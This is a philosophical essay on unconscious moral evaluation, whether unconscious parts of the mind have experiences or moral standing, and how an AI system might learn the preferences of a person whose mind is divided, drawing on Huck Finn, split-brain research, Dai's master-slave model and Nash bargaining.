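Other researchers have tried to detect moral evaluations that people don't intend to make. Daryl Cameron and colleagues (2017) showed people two words in quick succession and asked whether the second named something morally wrong. People were told to ignore the first word, but when it was one such as "murder", they were more likely to call a harmless second act wrong. Those it influenced most tended to feel guilt more readily and to have fewer psychopathic traits. Because people saw both words, the experiment shows that they can't always stop themselves evaluating murder, but it doesn't show that they do so without awareness.

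Ana Gantman and Jay Van Bavel claimed in 2014 that people perceive moral words more readily than other words. They flashed words and non-words so briefly that people could hardly see them, and asked which were real words. People recognised words such as "kill" and "should" more often than words such as "die" and "could". Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl replied in 2015 that words for clothing, such as "pyjamas", produce the same effect. Moral words are related in meaning, as clothing words are, so reading one makes the next easier to recognise. If this explains the effect, it does not depend on the words being moral.

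In *Morality extracted under crowding impairs face identification*, Shirai and Ogawa (2022) used faces instead. Sixteen students learned to associate two faces with stories that included misdeeds, such as hiding a company's income, and two with harmless stories, such as buying T-shirts. The faces then appeared at the edge of their vision for a fifth of a second, sometimes surrounded by six others, which makes a face harder to identify. When the faces were surrounded, the students recognised the "bad" people better than the people from the harmless stories. They also tended to answer "bad person" when unsure, but this did not explain the whole result.

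The students could still see a good deal in the crowd, where their d′ was 1.97, far better than guessing, compared with 2.48 without it. The task also required them only to remember which faces went with the bad stories. Recognising a face as a cheat's is at most a reaction to something morally relevant, since the students had already made the moral judgement when they read the stories.

### Huckleberry Finn

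Philosophers have looked for a better case in Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a boy from Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Everyone Huck knows regards slaves as property. He feels increasingly guilty about robbing Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never harmed him, and eventually sets off in a canoe to report Jim. As he leaves, Jim calls Huck his only friend. Huck then meets two men hunting for runaways, who ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white. He keeps them away from the raft by letting them think his father is on board with smallpox, and afterwards he feels that he has done wrong.

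Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, sees this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Sympathy in his sense is a feeling for someone in trouble, which may lead us to help but is not a judgement that we ought to. A mother may be too sorry for her screaming child to let the doctor examine him, even though she knows she should. Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favour turning Jim in. Jim's words make Huck feel sick but give him no new argument. On this reading, Huck's conscience was the only part of him making a judgement, so no other part of him judged better.

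In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly accepts that Huck might have been merely squeamish, in which case he would deserve no praise. But she prefers a reading in which Huck comes to see Jim as a person without thinking it over, because he constantly notices during their journey that Jim talks, hopes and worries much as he does. Huck even finds himself apologising to Jim, which would be unthinkable if he saw him as property. On this reading, Huck can't betray Jim because Jim is a person, which is also what makes betraying him wrong. So Huck acts for a moral reason without knowing that it is one.

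We could distinguish the two readings by changing the story. A squeamish boy should be able to report Jim by letter, if he didn't have to see what happened next. He might also find it just as hard to hand over a whimpering dog. A boy who had come to see Jim as a person would hesitate over the letter too, and would mind deceiving Jim even if Jim never found out. The smallpox story is some evidence against squeamishness, because a boy who couldn't get the words out would not have needed to invent it. But the sympathy Bennett describes could make someone resourceful too, as the mother might be if she decided to hide her child from the doctor.

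Even if Arpaly is right, Huck has no hidden opinion that he ought to help Jim. Arpaly says explicitly that this belief is nowhere in his head. Huck simply responds to Jim better than his principles allow. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) similarly argues, against the philosopher James Montmarquet, that Huck can deserve praise without a moral belief, since many everyday moral responses don't depend on such beliefs.

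A later paper by Arpaly, also called *Moral Worth*, gives a test for separating concern for what makes acts right from concern for rightness itself. In it, a very clever book persuades two good people that morality requires something terrible, which they have always refused to do. Diana, who cares about doing whatever is right, starts doing it. Deirdre, who cares about the people it would hurt, says that morality can get lost. Huck is like Deirdre. So is Ted, who thinks that drinking is immoral but buys a drink for a friend in distress because he wants her to feel better. Ted knows what he wants and why, but he doesn't think of his reason as moral. A person can therefore be fully conscious of the moral reason he acts for and be wrong only about what kind of reason it is.

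Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that Huck is unaware of his moral reasons. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual part of the brain respond to things they say they can't see. On Arpaly's reading, Huck similarly responds to moral reasons he isn't aware of. But when Twain read the episode to audiences in the 1890s, he added a line in which Huck can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. On Holton's reading, Huck is torn between two moral views, one from his upbringing and one from his friendship with Jim. He is aware of both, though he can put only one into words.

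Arpaly answers that it doesn't matter what Twain meant, as long as someone could be like the Huck of the example. Holton replies that we should then be able to find real people like Huck, and argues that the usual examples aren't like him. Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis by employing them, knew that he was acting against an atrocity. People also like to think well of themselves, so someone with a good motive will usually notice it.

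Holton does not rule out moral blindsight. He mentions that cyclists turn left by first steering slightly to the right, and that most of them don't know they do it. People might do small kindnesses in the same way. A teacher could regularly give a shy pupil a little longer to answer without realising it. Such a habit would be easier to hide from oneself than a decision to lie to slave-hunters, because the habit doesn't require deliberation.

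*The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* proposes that Huck could grasp something as a moral reason through a particular kind of feeling, without believing that it is one. This would give him the most demanding of the three abilities. But the feeling is conscious, so his case would not help show that the unconscious can grasp moral reasons.

Twain's own childhood may be a better example than Huck's. When Twain was ten, he saw a man kill a slave by throwing a lump of iron ore at him. Twain believed that the man had a right to do it, but remembered that it seemed "somehow wrong, though why wrong I was not deep enough to explain". If his memory was accurate, he consciously judged the killing wrong, against everything he had been taught, without knowing why. But he wrote this about fifty years later, long after he had rejected slavery.

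### Intuition as something learned

Peter Railton's theory could explain how a boy might come to see more than his principles allow. Railton (2017) argues in *Moral Learning* that moral intuitions often result from learning, and that we learn morality in much the same way as we learn about the physical world. The brain builds models that predict what people will do and how it will affect them, and corrects the models when the predictions fail. We can't introspect most of this process, and become aware only of the result, as a feeling that something is right or wrong, just as a sentence can sound odd before we know what is wrong with it.

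Railton counts this kind of learning as moral if it leads to evaluations that are impartial, general, consistent and independent of anyone's authority, that take account of harm and benefit to others, and that guide how the person thinks and acts. By about age four, children treat hurting someone as more serious than breaking a social rule, and resist hurting someone even if an adult makes a rule that they should. From about age six, a few children refuse to eat meat even though their families eat it, so they can't simply be copying their families. Their reason is usually that they don't want animals to suffer.

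Railton also cites experiments in which babies watch one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it down, and then prefer the helper. That evidence now looks much weaker. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and could include 567 of them in the analysis. Of the babies who watched the puppets on the hill, 49 per cent chose the helper, which is what we would expect by chance. The findings about older children don't depend on this result, but those children have already heard a great deal of moral instruction.

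A learning system can also learn the wrong things. Railton thinks that much prejudice comes from unrepresentative experience, because people grow up in one family and one part of society. He would expect it to weaken when people from different groups work together towards a common goal, and reviews of the research suggest that it does. Huck's case fits this explanation well. His neighbours taught him that Jim was property, but he had spent weeks on a raft with Jim, and few of them had any similar experience. However, Huck's conscience was also learned, so a moral reaction isn't reliable just because it is learned.

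To test whether a reaction reflects moral competence, we could change the morally important facts of a case while keeping it equally vivid, then change how vivid it is while keeping those facts the same. Suppose a manager sincerely believes that his firm owes nothing to temporary workers, but hesitates to cut one woman's hours. If he hesitates only when she is crying in his office, he is reacting to her tears. But if he hesitates whenever the firm has promised a worker the hours, even when the worker is just a name on a spreadsheet, he is responding to the promise. The evidence of moral competence would be stronger if he also hesitated over a kind of promise he had never encountered before, and stopped hesitating when he learned that the worker had released the firm from it.

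Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson tested part of this question in 2015. People read about a man called Francis West, who had broken into his neighbours' houses and done a lot of damage. They then reacted negatively to his face on an indirect measure. Mann and Ferguson then told them that the houses had been on fire and that West had gone in to rescue children. People's reactions to his face became positive almost at once, although the damage was the same. An association between West and damage would not have changed so quickly, so the reaction must have depended on what people understood him to be doing.

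But Mann and Ferguson's participants had consciously read about the fire, and their reactions may simply have followed their conscious change of mind. The manager would be a stronger case, because he doesn't believe the promise matters. If he still hesitated only over workers who had been given a promise, and sincerely couldn't say what made those cases harder, he would be applying a principle he neither knew about nor accepted. But to grasp the promise as a reason, he would also have to be able to weigh it against other reasons, such as the risk that keeping it would bankrupt the firm.

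## Whether unconscious parts have experiences or moral standing

Something has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, so that we could wrong it. If the manager cuts the hours he promised, he may owe the worker an apology, but nobody would think he owed one to whatever made him hesitate. In the comments on *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, Alexander argued that his own unconscious has no moral standing.

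1. By definition, the unconscious has no experiences.
2. Only beings with experiences deserve moral consideration.
3. So the unconscious, which has "no more awareness than a rock", deserves no more consideration than a rock.
4. So its wishes carry no moral weight.

He thought he had no selfish reason to care about it either. He used "I" to mean wherever his experiences are, so a happy or unhappy unconscious would affect him only by influencing his conscious mind.

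The drinker feels his craving, so Alexander can't mean that nobody experiences it. He said that he felt his own lust but the lust itself felt nothing. He thought the alternative absurd, and asked whether, if his desire were unhappy at being unfulfilled, that unhappiness would have feelings too. But Hanson needed to claim only that some part of the mind has both a desire and feelings, as a person does, not that the desire itself has feelings. His claim therefore leads to no regress.

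### An experience nobody reports

Alexander's definition doesn't rule out an unconscious part with its own experiences. It implies only that the unconscious adds nothing to the experience of the self that is speaking. Alexander allowed that his unconscious might be a "different person" with its own experiences, but said he had never heard anyone propose this and knew of no evidence for it.

Hanson replied that he couldn't see why the parts of Alexander's mind other than the one he was talking to should lack qualia. Dai raised a similar doubt about a toy model in which an unconscious "master" shapes what a conscious "slave" wants. When a commenter asked whether the master was literally unconscious, Dai said they could assume so, but added, "Maybe the master is conscious but just can't speak?"

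An experience could also belong to the speaking self without that self noticing it, as the philosopher Derek Shiller suggests in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Derek Shiller, January 24, 2017* (2017). He compares this to how we think our whole field of view is in colour, although our eyes take in little colour at the edges. A dull ache might spoil the drinker's evening without his ever attending to it. If he does feel it, the feeling is his own, so there is no second being to consider.

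### What silence shows

Split-brain patients, discussed earlier as possible cases of two agents in one head, also show how little we can conclude when someone says they felt nothing. WashU's *Splitting the difference* (2018) describes a test in which a patient holds a pipe in the left hand and a pen in the right. Asked what they are holding, patients mention the pen and say the left hand is numb. But if the left hand is then given a pen and paper, it can draw a pipe. Touch from the left hand goes to the right hemisphere, which cannot speak.

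The drawing shows that the right hemisphere has information about the pipe, but a machine could have that information too. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter nevertheless thinks that these patients contain two conscious subjects. In her post on *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, she argues that a thinker is a system whose mental states affect one another directly, as when seeing a key leads straight to the belief that there is a key. After the operation, this happens mostly within each half of the brain. The speaking half may learn that the other half has seen a key only when the patient watches his left hand pick out a picture of one.

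Godfrey-Smith, reviewing Schechter's book *Self-Consciousness and 'Split' Brains*, was partly convinced. He was impressed by reports that when experimenters showed a picture to the right hemisphere, the patient's left hand sometimes wrote the answer on the back of the right hand, and an experimenter had to say "Don't write!" Writing where the other hemisphere could feel it looks like an attempt to tell that hemisphere something, because a hand that was merely acting compulsively, as happens in some people with brain damage, might as easily write on the table.

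Schechter's critics point to how much remains united. In *Split-Brain* (2020), de Haan, Corballis and colleagues note that patients behave normally in company and say they feel unchanged after surgery, which would be surprising if half of the brain had a separate conscious mind that couldn't speak. And since Pinto's patients could report that something had appeared on their left, patients in older experiments who said they had seen "nothing" may have meant that they couldn't identify or name it. *Visual integration across fixation* reports two experiments in which what appeared on the two sides wasn't combined automatically but could still be combined deliberately. It concludes that the conscious mind stays whole and only unconscious processing is divided.

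Other philosophers, including Tim Bayne and David Chalmers, have suggested that a split-brain patient has a single experience of everything on both sides but can't use all of it together. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* argues instead that some patients' experiences are divided, even if each patient is one subject. De Haan and eleven co-authors, including Schechter and Bayne, agree that there isn't enough evidence to decide.

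Even so, the cases weaken Alexander's inference from what he can report. In another post, Schechter writes that when the silent half has done something, the speaking half may explain, "I must have done it unconsciously". If Schechter is right, that explanation is wrong, because the silent half did it consciously.

The drinker's craving is a much weaker candidate. Schechter requires a thinker to be able to perceive, want and decide, so a visual system alone wouldn't count, and presumably a craving wouldn't either. Nothing in the drinker has tried to get a message past him either. And even if his right hemisphere has experiences of its own, we have no reason to think it is the part that wants whiskey.

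### Many subjects in an ordinary brain

Some writers think that ordinary brains contain hidden subjects too. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules examined this hypothesis for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?* The argument for the hypothesis is that some parts of the brain would be conscious if they operated alone, and that a part that would be conscious alone is still conscious within a larger conscious system.

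The best evidence for the premise about isolated parts concerns whole hemispheres. *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes operations that remove or disconnect one hemisphere and usually leave the patient conscious and able to hold a job. Doctors can also anesthetize one hemisphere at a time to see what the other can do.

Suppose the drinker's left hemisphere is anaesthetised while his right stays conscious. When the left wakes up, does the right stop having a mind of its own? Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, argues that if minds depend only on the intrinsic physical properties of things like brains, a typical brain hosts many minds at once. On that assumption, a change elsewhere in the head couldn't by itself end the right hemisphere's mind. But waking the left hemisphere also changes what happens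 inside the right, because the two start exchanging signals. On Schechter's account, they would then count as one thinker again, since what one half sees could lead directly to what the other believes.

Shiller accepts that an intact brain has at least two conscious subjects, who normally don't notice each other because they receive the same information. De Haan and colleagues mention the same implication as a reason to doubt that split-brain patients have two conscious subjects. In *Counting Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) take a view like Nagel's and argue that the number of conscious subjects in a system can be indeterminate.

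For parts smaller than a hemisphere, the evidence is thinner and the possible numbers are enormous. If *p* is the probability that a brain divides into *N* conscious parts, and otherwise there is just one subject, the expected number of subjects is:

*pN* + (1 − *p*)

A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, and some insects have fewer than 10,000. If every 10,000 cells formed a conscious part, *N* would be 8.6 million. Suppose the two premises and the claim that groups this small are conscious each have a 5 per cent probability. Then *p* is 0.05³, or 0.000125, and the expected number is about 1,076. Even someone almost certain that the drinker's brain contains only one conscious mind would therefore have to expect about a thousand others.

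Fischer and colleagues advise against acting on such figures. The probabilities are guesses that a new argument could easily change, and someone could invent an opposite theory in which small brains have the most intense feelings because they cannot moderate them. The calculation also gives the cynics little support, because a conscious part might feel nothing good or bad, and a cluster of 10,000 cells that did feel something would probably have no view about whiskey.

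### Looking for a feeling without a report

Researchers usually find out which brain activity goes with experience by asking people what they experience, so they can't easily detect an experience that nobody reports. Muehlhauser recounts the philosopher Ned Block's discussion of G.K., a patient whose brain injury stopped him noticing things on his left when there was also something on his right. When G.K. denied seeing a face on the left, a brain region that responds to faces was almost as active as when he reported one. He may have experienced the face without knowing it, or the activity may have lacked something that experience requires, and in either case he would have denied seeing the face.

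We therefore have to rely partly on theories of consciousness, and several of them count against hidden subjects. Functionalism defines a mental state by how it relates to the senses, to behaviour and to other mental states. A fruit fly has about 200,000 nerve cells and a human brain has several hundred thousand times as many, but it doesn't follow that the human brain contains that many fly minds. Fischer and colleagues point out that a patch of human brain evolved to do one part of a larger job, so it is very unlikely to be organised like a fly's brain, which evolved to run a whole animal. Some abilities that consciousness may require, such as selective attention, also seem to involve combining information from across the brain, so we shouldn't expect to find thousands of copies of them.

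Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once, including those for memory, planning and speech. A wish that reached only the systems steering the drinker's feet would not be conscious. Michael St. Jules has objected that a part of the brain can also share information among its own smaller parts, and that the theory doesn't explain why sharing must extend across the whole brain. Fischer and colleagues, including St. Jules, answer that many such theories only describe what accompanies people's reports of experience. If so, we can't use these theories to show that parts unable to report anything have experiences, or that they lack them.

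Under higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of being in it, which would rule out most hidden experiences. Supporters point to complicated processes that seem to be unconscious, such as those behind blindsight. Muehlhauser notes that this argument assumes such processes involve no hidden experience, which is the point in dispute. Integrated information theory, which equates consciousness with a measure of how far a system integrates information, has the opposite implication. Some of its supporters think that many processes we call unconscious are conscious without our knowing. Muehlhauser finds the theory hard to accept, partly because it implies that some very simple systems have huge amounts of consciousness.

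Alexander is probably right that nothing in him feels frustrated when he resists an urge, though his definition doesn't support this. We have no evidence of such a feeling, and an urge lacks most of the abilities that lead people to suspect a second subject of experience in split-brain patients.

### Must something feel in order to matter?

Muehlhauser leans towards Alexander's view that experience is necessary for moral standing. If a fish isn't conscious, he isn't sure he cares whether it gets what it wants, any more than he cares whether a chess computer wins. He imagines spraining his ankle while playing soccer and not noticing the injury for five seconds, until the pain starts. He hopes nothing like that pain happens to fish, but if an injured fish undergoes only what happened in him during those five seconds, he isn't sure it matters.

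The ankle example is persuasive about pain, but he probably wasn't trying to protect the ankle during those five seconds either. A better test would involve someone who is conscious and has desires, but feels nothing when they are satisfied or frustrated. Muehlhauser discusses a fictional character like this, called Phenumb. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who invented Phenumb in 1999, thought he still deserved sympathy. Suppose Phenumb spends ten years building a boat and a vandal burns it. He isn't upset, but he has lost what he worked for, and the fire seems to have harmed him. This is the strongest case against requiring a bad feeling for every harm. It doesn't show that a being with no experiences at all can be harmed, because Phenumb still has experiences, such as seeing the boat and hearing the sounds of the harbour.

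Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini take that further step in *AI Wellbeing*. On one common theory, a person's life goes better when they get what they want, whether or not they find out. So a man who wants his friends to like him is worse off if they secretly despise him, even if he never suspects it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask why a being must be able to feel anything to be harmed, if a harm doesn't have to be felt to count. They argue that some AI agents may already have desires in the relevant sense, and so may have wellbeing.

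On this view, though, too many things may count as having desires. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a program that plays the video game Mario by searching for a route through each level. It has a goal of sorts and plans how to reach it, but few people would think they had harmed it by unplugging it halfway. A defender of the desire view can reply that the program doesn't really want anything, but they then have to explain what real wanting involves without appealing to feeling.

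François Kammerer (2022) reaches a similar position by questioning our confidence in experience. We think experience has a special value because of how it seems when we look inward. If the mind is wholly physical, he argues, looking inward probably misleads us about what experience is, and we should stop basing ethics on experience. One alternative is to base ethics on desires. But we can be wrong about what something is and still be right that it is bad, as people were about the plague. Muehlhauser also thinks consciousness isn't what it seems, and says his view of pain never depended on consciousness being what it seems.

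Others emphasise agency. Shelly Kagan argued in *How to Count Animals* (2019) that a being that pursues its own goals could count morally even if it couldn't feel. Joshua Shepherd (2023) more cautiously thinks the claim that consciousness is necessary for moral standing is too uncertain to guide policy, so we should take seriously the possibility that other psychological features are enough. Companies are a problem for the agency view. A company can pursue a goal for decades and abandon it for good reasons, yet if its owners close it down, we worry about the staff and customers and don't think the company itself has been wronged. One could answer that people do all of a company's thinking for it, but the drinker also does much of the thinking that serves his craving, so this answer would count against the craving's moral standing too.

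### The laptop that gives advice

Alexander imagined installing a program on a laptop that detects beautiful women nearby and displays the words "mate with this woman". He would feel no obligation to listen to it, and he saw no reason to treat the program in his brain that produces lust any differently. He thought it shouldn't gain "reflected glory" from being in the same skull as more impressive things.

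He is surely right about the laptop, but everyone in the dispute can agree with him. The machine presumably has no experiences. It doesn't want anything either, because it responds to a cue and would do nothing if we closed the lid. The message on the screen sounds like a wish only because a programmer phrased it as an order.

The case is harder if the laptop learns its owner's tastes, books tables at restaurants where he is likely to meet someone, and finds another way to arrange a meeting when he cancels. It might then have a preference by the standard used earlier. On the desire view, switching it off may frustrate something that counts for a little, while on Alexander's view the owner is still just switching off a laptop. Most people would probably side with Alexander. If the laptop could also explain why it thought its owner was lonely, listen to his objections and give up the project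 when they were good, switching it off would feel less trivial, perhaps partly because we would start to wonder whether it had experiences.

Lust seems most like the original laptop, and the addict's pursuit of his drug seems most like the improved one. But the improved laptop does its own planning, whereas the addict who lies to his doctor plans with the same mind he uses for everything else.

A commenter objected to Alexander that the unconscious is far more valuable than any laptop, because we get its results without having to read a screen. When we recognise a face, for example, we simply know who it is. That is a reason to value the unconscious as a tool, but the commenter admitted that he didn't know why anybody should have to follow its choice of values. He also doubted that Alexander could remove the lust and still be himself. This doubt matters more, because the lust may be part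 of Alexander in a way that a laptop's advice isn't part of its owner.

### Whose wish is it?

The table shows what follows if we consider only the part of the mind that is supposed to have the wish.

| | Only beings with experiences have standing | Desires or agency can be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The part has experiences | Its wish may count, most clearly if refusal feels bad to it | Its wish may count even if refusal doesn't feel bad |
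| The part has no experiences | Its wish counts for nothing | Its wish may count if the part really has desires or is an agent |

Alexander's conclusion fits the bottom-left cell of the table, and the evidence about urges makes the bottom row more likely than the top. A simple urge would have no moral standing in the bottom-right cell either, because it isn't aimed at an outcome and there is no agent behind it.

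But the last step of his argument doesn't follow, even if the rest is correct. He concluded that the unconscious's wishes have no weight because the unconscious has no moral standing. This assumes that a wish can matter only for the sake of the part of the mind that produces it. A person's stomach has no moral standing, but their hunger still gives others a reason to offer them lunch, because the person is the one who is hungry.

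An unconscious wish can matter in the same way. Suppose a woman says she is glad to be rid of her brother, whom she hasn't spoken to for years. She doesn't notice that she keeps choosing holidays near his town, or that she feels low every year around his birthday. A friend who works out that she misses him has a reason to mention it, because the woman herself would be better off if she saw him again. The friend can have this reason without believing that a lonely second self lives inside her.

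The drinker's craving is also his own, and he is the one who goes without when he walks past the bar. He may have excellent reasons to refuse it, including the harm it has already done to him and his children. If Alexander is right about the unconscious, the drinker can refuse without wronging any part of himself, but he still bears the discomfort of refusing.

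## Whose preferences within a person an AI should learn

A friend who guesses that a woman misses her brother can say so once and leave the decision to her. An AI system that booked her holidays and sorted her messages would have to act every day on some view of what she wanted. In 2009 Dai invented a simple imaginary mind to test formal methods of extracting a person's preferences. If a method gives a strange answer for a mind this simple, we have little reason to trust it with a real one.

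### A mind with two parts

Dai's imaginary mind contains two agents. The unconscious part, which he called the master, wants health, sex, status and power. The conscious part, which he called the slave, decides everything the person says and does. The unconscious part can influence the conscious part only by giving it pleasure or pain and by changing what it wants for its own sake. The conscious part wants pleasure, freedom from pain, and whatever else the unconscious part has made it want. It normally doesn't know what the unconscious part is doing, so its interests seem to change for no reason.

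Dai gives the example of a number theorist whose unconscious part has made him obsessed with mathematics as a way to gain status. When circumstances change, the unconscious part edits his values, and he has a sudden revelation that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that he should go into politics and philanthropy.

Dai thought the model explained several familiar facts. The number theorist can honestly say he loves mathematics for its own sake, because the part of him that talks doesn't know how he came to love it. People can sincerely seek power to help others, then lose interest in helping once their power is secure. Most people want pleasure but would refuse a wire in the brain that supplied it constantly, because it would leave them little chance of gaining status. Dai admitted that the model ignores akrasia completely.

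### The number theorist's three possible answers

An AI system learning what the number theorist wants could treat him as a single agent whose love of mathematics is only a means to status. Dai compared the conscious part to a subroutine, whose task is not the purpose of the whole program. The AI would then help the man gain status, and it wouldn't matter whether he did so by proving theorems or by winning elections.

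Dai saw two objections. First, supposedly only the conscious part is conscious, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally, as Alexander had argued. Second, the conscious part is in charge from day to day and might rebel. During a period when it cared about other people, it could program an altruistic AI and switch it on before the unconscious part had time to delete the altruism.

The AI could instead serve only the conscious part, but then the values it learned would depend on when it studied the man. In March it would learn to support his mathematics, and in May, after the revelation, his charities. Dai thought this randomness seemed wrong. A commenter disagreed, because chance partly determines whom we fall in love with, and we love them all the same. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks chance origins discredit a value, but it leaves open what an AI that learned the man's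 values in March should do for him in May.

Readers also disagreed about whether such edits harm anyone. One said that if a boy's conscious part could have kept its values for ever, he would still love sweets and Xbox games and think girls were icky. Another was glad to have outgrown all this, but said the change was "tantamount to death" for the person he had been 15 years earlier. Dai, who had been thinking of the philosopher Bertrand Russell, added that he now had more sympathy for people who largely give up their old interests for political causes.

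The last possibility, which Dai attributed to Hanson, was a compromise between the two parts. Dai said he didn't understand the reason for it. A commenter explained that the unconscious part is slow to notice that the conscious part's values need adjusting, and that the conscious part suffers because it can't anticipate the changes. Both could gain if the conscious part held values that needed fewer adjustments. The number theorist, for instance, might move early into a branch of mathematics that politicians care about. The commenter saw one large drawback, which is that hypocrisy helps people attract allies, so a man whose stated values matched his hidden ones might have fewer friends.

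### Doubts about the hidden part

Several commenters doubted that anything in a real person resembles the unconscious part of the model. One argued that if the unconscious controlled pain and cared about status, it would switch pain off whenever that served its aims, so torture wouldn't hurt. The same commenter thought a status-seeker would be unlikely to choose mathematics. Perhaps people instead have a general tendency to become obsessed with whatever their society encourages, because societies have needed skills as different as digging and whaling.

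Another commenter said that people are like slaves whose masters are dead, because evolution gave us our pleasures and fears but can't adjust them in response to what we do. Dai replied that the master he had meant was a part of the mind, not natural selection. pjeby objected that neither part was really an agent and that the conscious part could never run a person by itself. pjeby compared the conscious part to a computer's graphics chip, which draws pictures while other components do most of the computing.

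If these critics are right, an AI would find no second set of preferences to learn, but it couldn't ignore unconscious influences either. The commenter who thought the masters were dead also said that these influences are a critical part of the conscious self, and that we could no more remove them than the cerebellum. An AI that tried to learn only the number theorist's conscious values would still learn values that unconscious influences had helped to shape.

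### The press office

Alexander extended the model in 2010 to include akrasia. His main change was to let the unconscious part control actions, while the conscious part controls only speech and works like a public relations agency. He reasoned that most people lie badly, so someone who secretly wants sex and status will make more friends if his conscious part sincerely believes he wants love and honour.

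This arrangement would fail if the person never acted on his stated values. Other people would notice that his promises meant nothing, and eventually his conscious part would too. The unconscious part therefore has to support some good causes to keep both other people and the conscious part convinced. A man might give money to protect the rainforest because it would impress the woman he loves. He might also give a little when she isn't there, so that he can go on believing he cares about rainforests.

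Alexander thought this explained why he had once crossed the road to avoid a beggar. If the man had asked him for money, he would have had to give some or feel less compassionate, and crossing the road let him avoid both. Readers offered simpler explanations, such as a dislike of awkward encounters, which also leads people to ignore calls from telemarketers. One reader, who had never felt divided, thought the theory was as wrong as Freud's. Alexander conceded that the theory had other gaps. For example, he couldn't predict when the conscious part would openly criticise the unconscious, as when someone calls his own fear of flying silly.

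In this version, an AI that listened to people would learn values that partly serve to impress others, while one that watched them would learn selfish goals plus the effort of keeping up appearances. The stated values are still real, because they can change what people do. After Alexander thought about why he had crossed the road, he expected not to do it again. An AI would therefore strengthen the conscious part just by asking people about such inconsistencies.

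### Finding a compromise

An AI needs a rule for choosing a compromise. Suppose one part of the drinker wants whiskey, another wants him sober, and each scores three options from 0 to 10: drinking nightly, drinking only at weekends and never drinking. The first part gives nightly drinking a 10 and never drinking a 0. If it gives weekend drinking a 7, it is as happy with that as with a 70 per cent chance of drinking nightly and a 30 per cent chance of never drinking.

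| | Nightly | Weekends | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part that wants whiskey | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Part that wants sobriety | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Sum | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Sum, with the first part's scores tripled | 30 | 27 | 10 |
| Product | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| Product, with the first part's scores tripled | 0 | 126 | 0 |

Weekends get the highest total score. But the scale was arbitrary. If we had scored the first part's preferences from 0 to 30, that part would accept exactly the same gambles, but nightly drinking would get the highest total. To choose between the scales, we would have to know how much satisfaction in one part equals a given amount in the other. There may be no answer, because some human values may have no common measure, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out.

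The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 that avoids this problem. It picks the option with the largest value of

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two parts' scores for an option, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their scores for what happens if they fail to agree, which economists call the disagreement point. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are both zero, the rule picks weekends on either scale, because tripling one part's scores triples every product and leaves the order the same.

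The parts of a drinker can't walk away from a failed negotiation as two companies can. A disagreement point of zero would mean that, without a deal, each part gets something as bad as its worst option. They can't both get their worst options, because he can't drink every night and also never drink. So zero has to stand for a fourth outcome, such as a struggle so exhausting that he enjoys neither the whiskey nor his family, which is roughly what Hanson feared from an internal war.

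The disagreement point might instead be the drinker's present life. Suppose he drinks most nights and feels guilty about it, and that the first part scores this life 8 and the second scores it 1. Drinking only at weekends would now leave the first part worse off. If the parts can agree to alternate, and their scores average out over time, then under Nash's rule he would drink nightly in seven weeks out of twelve and only at weekends in the other five, for average scores of 8.75 and 2.5. Both scores are higher than before, but the deal favours the part that was already winning.

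Dai's and Alexander's models therefore imply different bargains, because the conscious part controls action in one and the unconscious part controls it in the other. Dai asked what the conscious part would owe the unconscious if it could take over completely by creating a powerful AI. The commenter who had explained compromise found this hard to imagine, because neither part can function without the other. But an AI could shift the balance of power between the parts without a takeover. For example, if it locked up the whiskey whenever the drinker asked it to at breakfast, the part that wants sobriety would have less need to compromise, and the AI would have helped decide the bargain it was supposed to discover.

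### Removing the mistakes

Economists have tried to find a person's real preferences without bargaining between parts of the person. Their method, called preference purification, treats some choices as mistakes and reconstructs what the person would have chosen without them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a version meant for doctors. A patient is unconscious, and their earlier answers to questions about risky treatments are inconsistent. The doctor estimates how far the patient misjudges probabilities and gives extra weight to losses, then calculates what the answers would have been without these biases.

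This works well when everyone agrees on what a mistake is. If two companies sell the same electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive one has presumably misread the prices. Other cases are harder. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. At least one of these figures looks irrational, but we can't tell which from the experiment.

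Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats people as if each contained a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. In their example, Joe chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. They also imagine a SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't establish which is better overall, he makes no error by taking whichever is more prominent. So removing all of Joe's mistakes may not reveal a settled preference.

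Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questioned the criticism that purified preferences have no basis in psychology. He argued that if Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can tell, without imagining anyone inside him, that he would rather have fruit.

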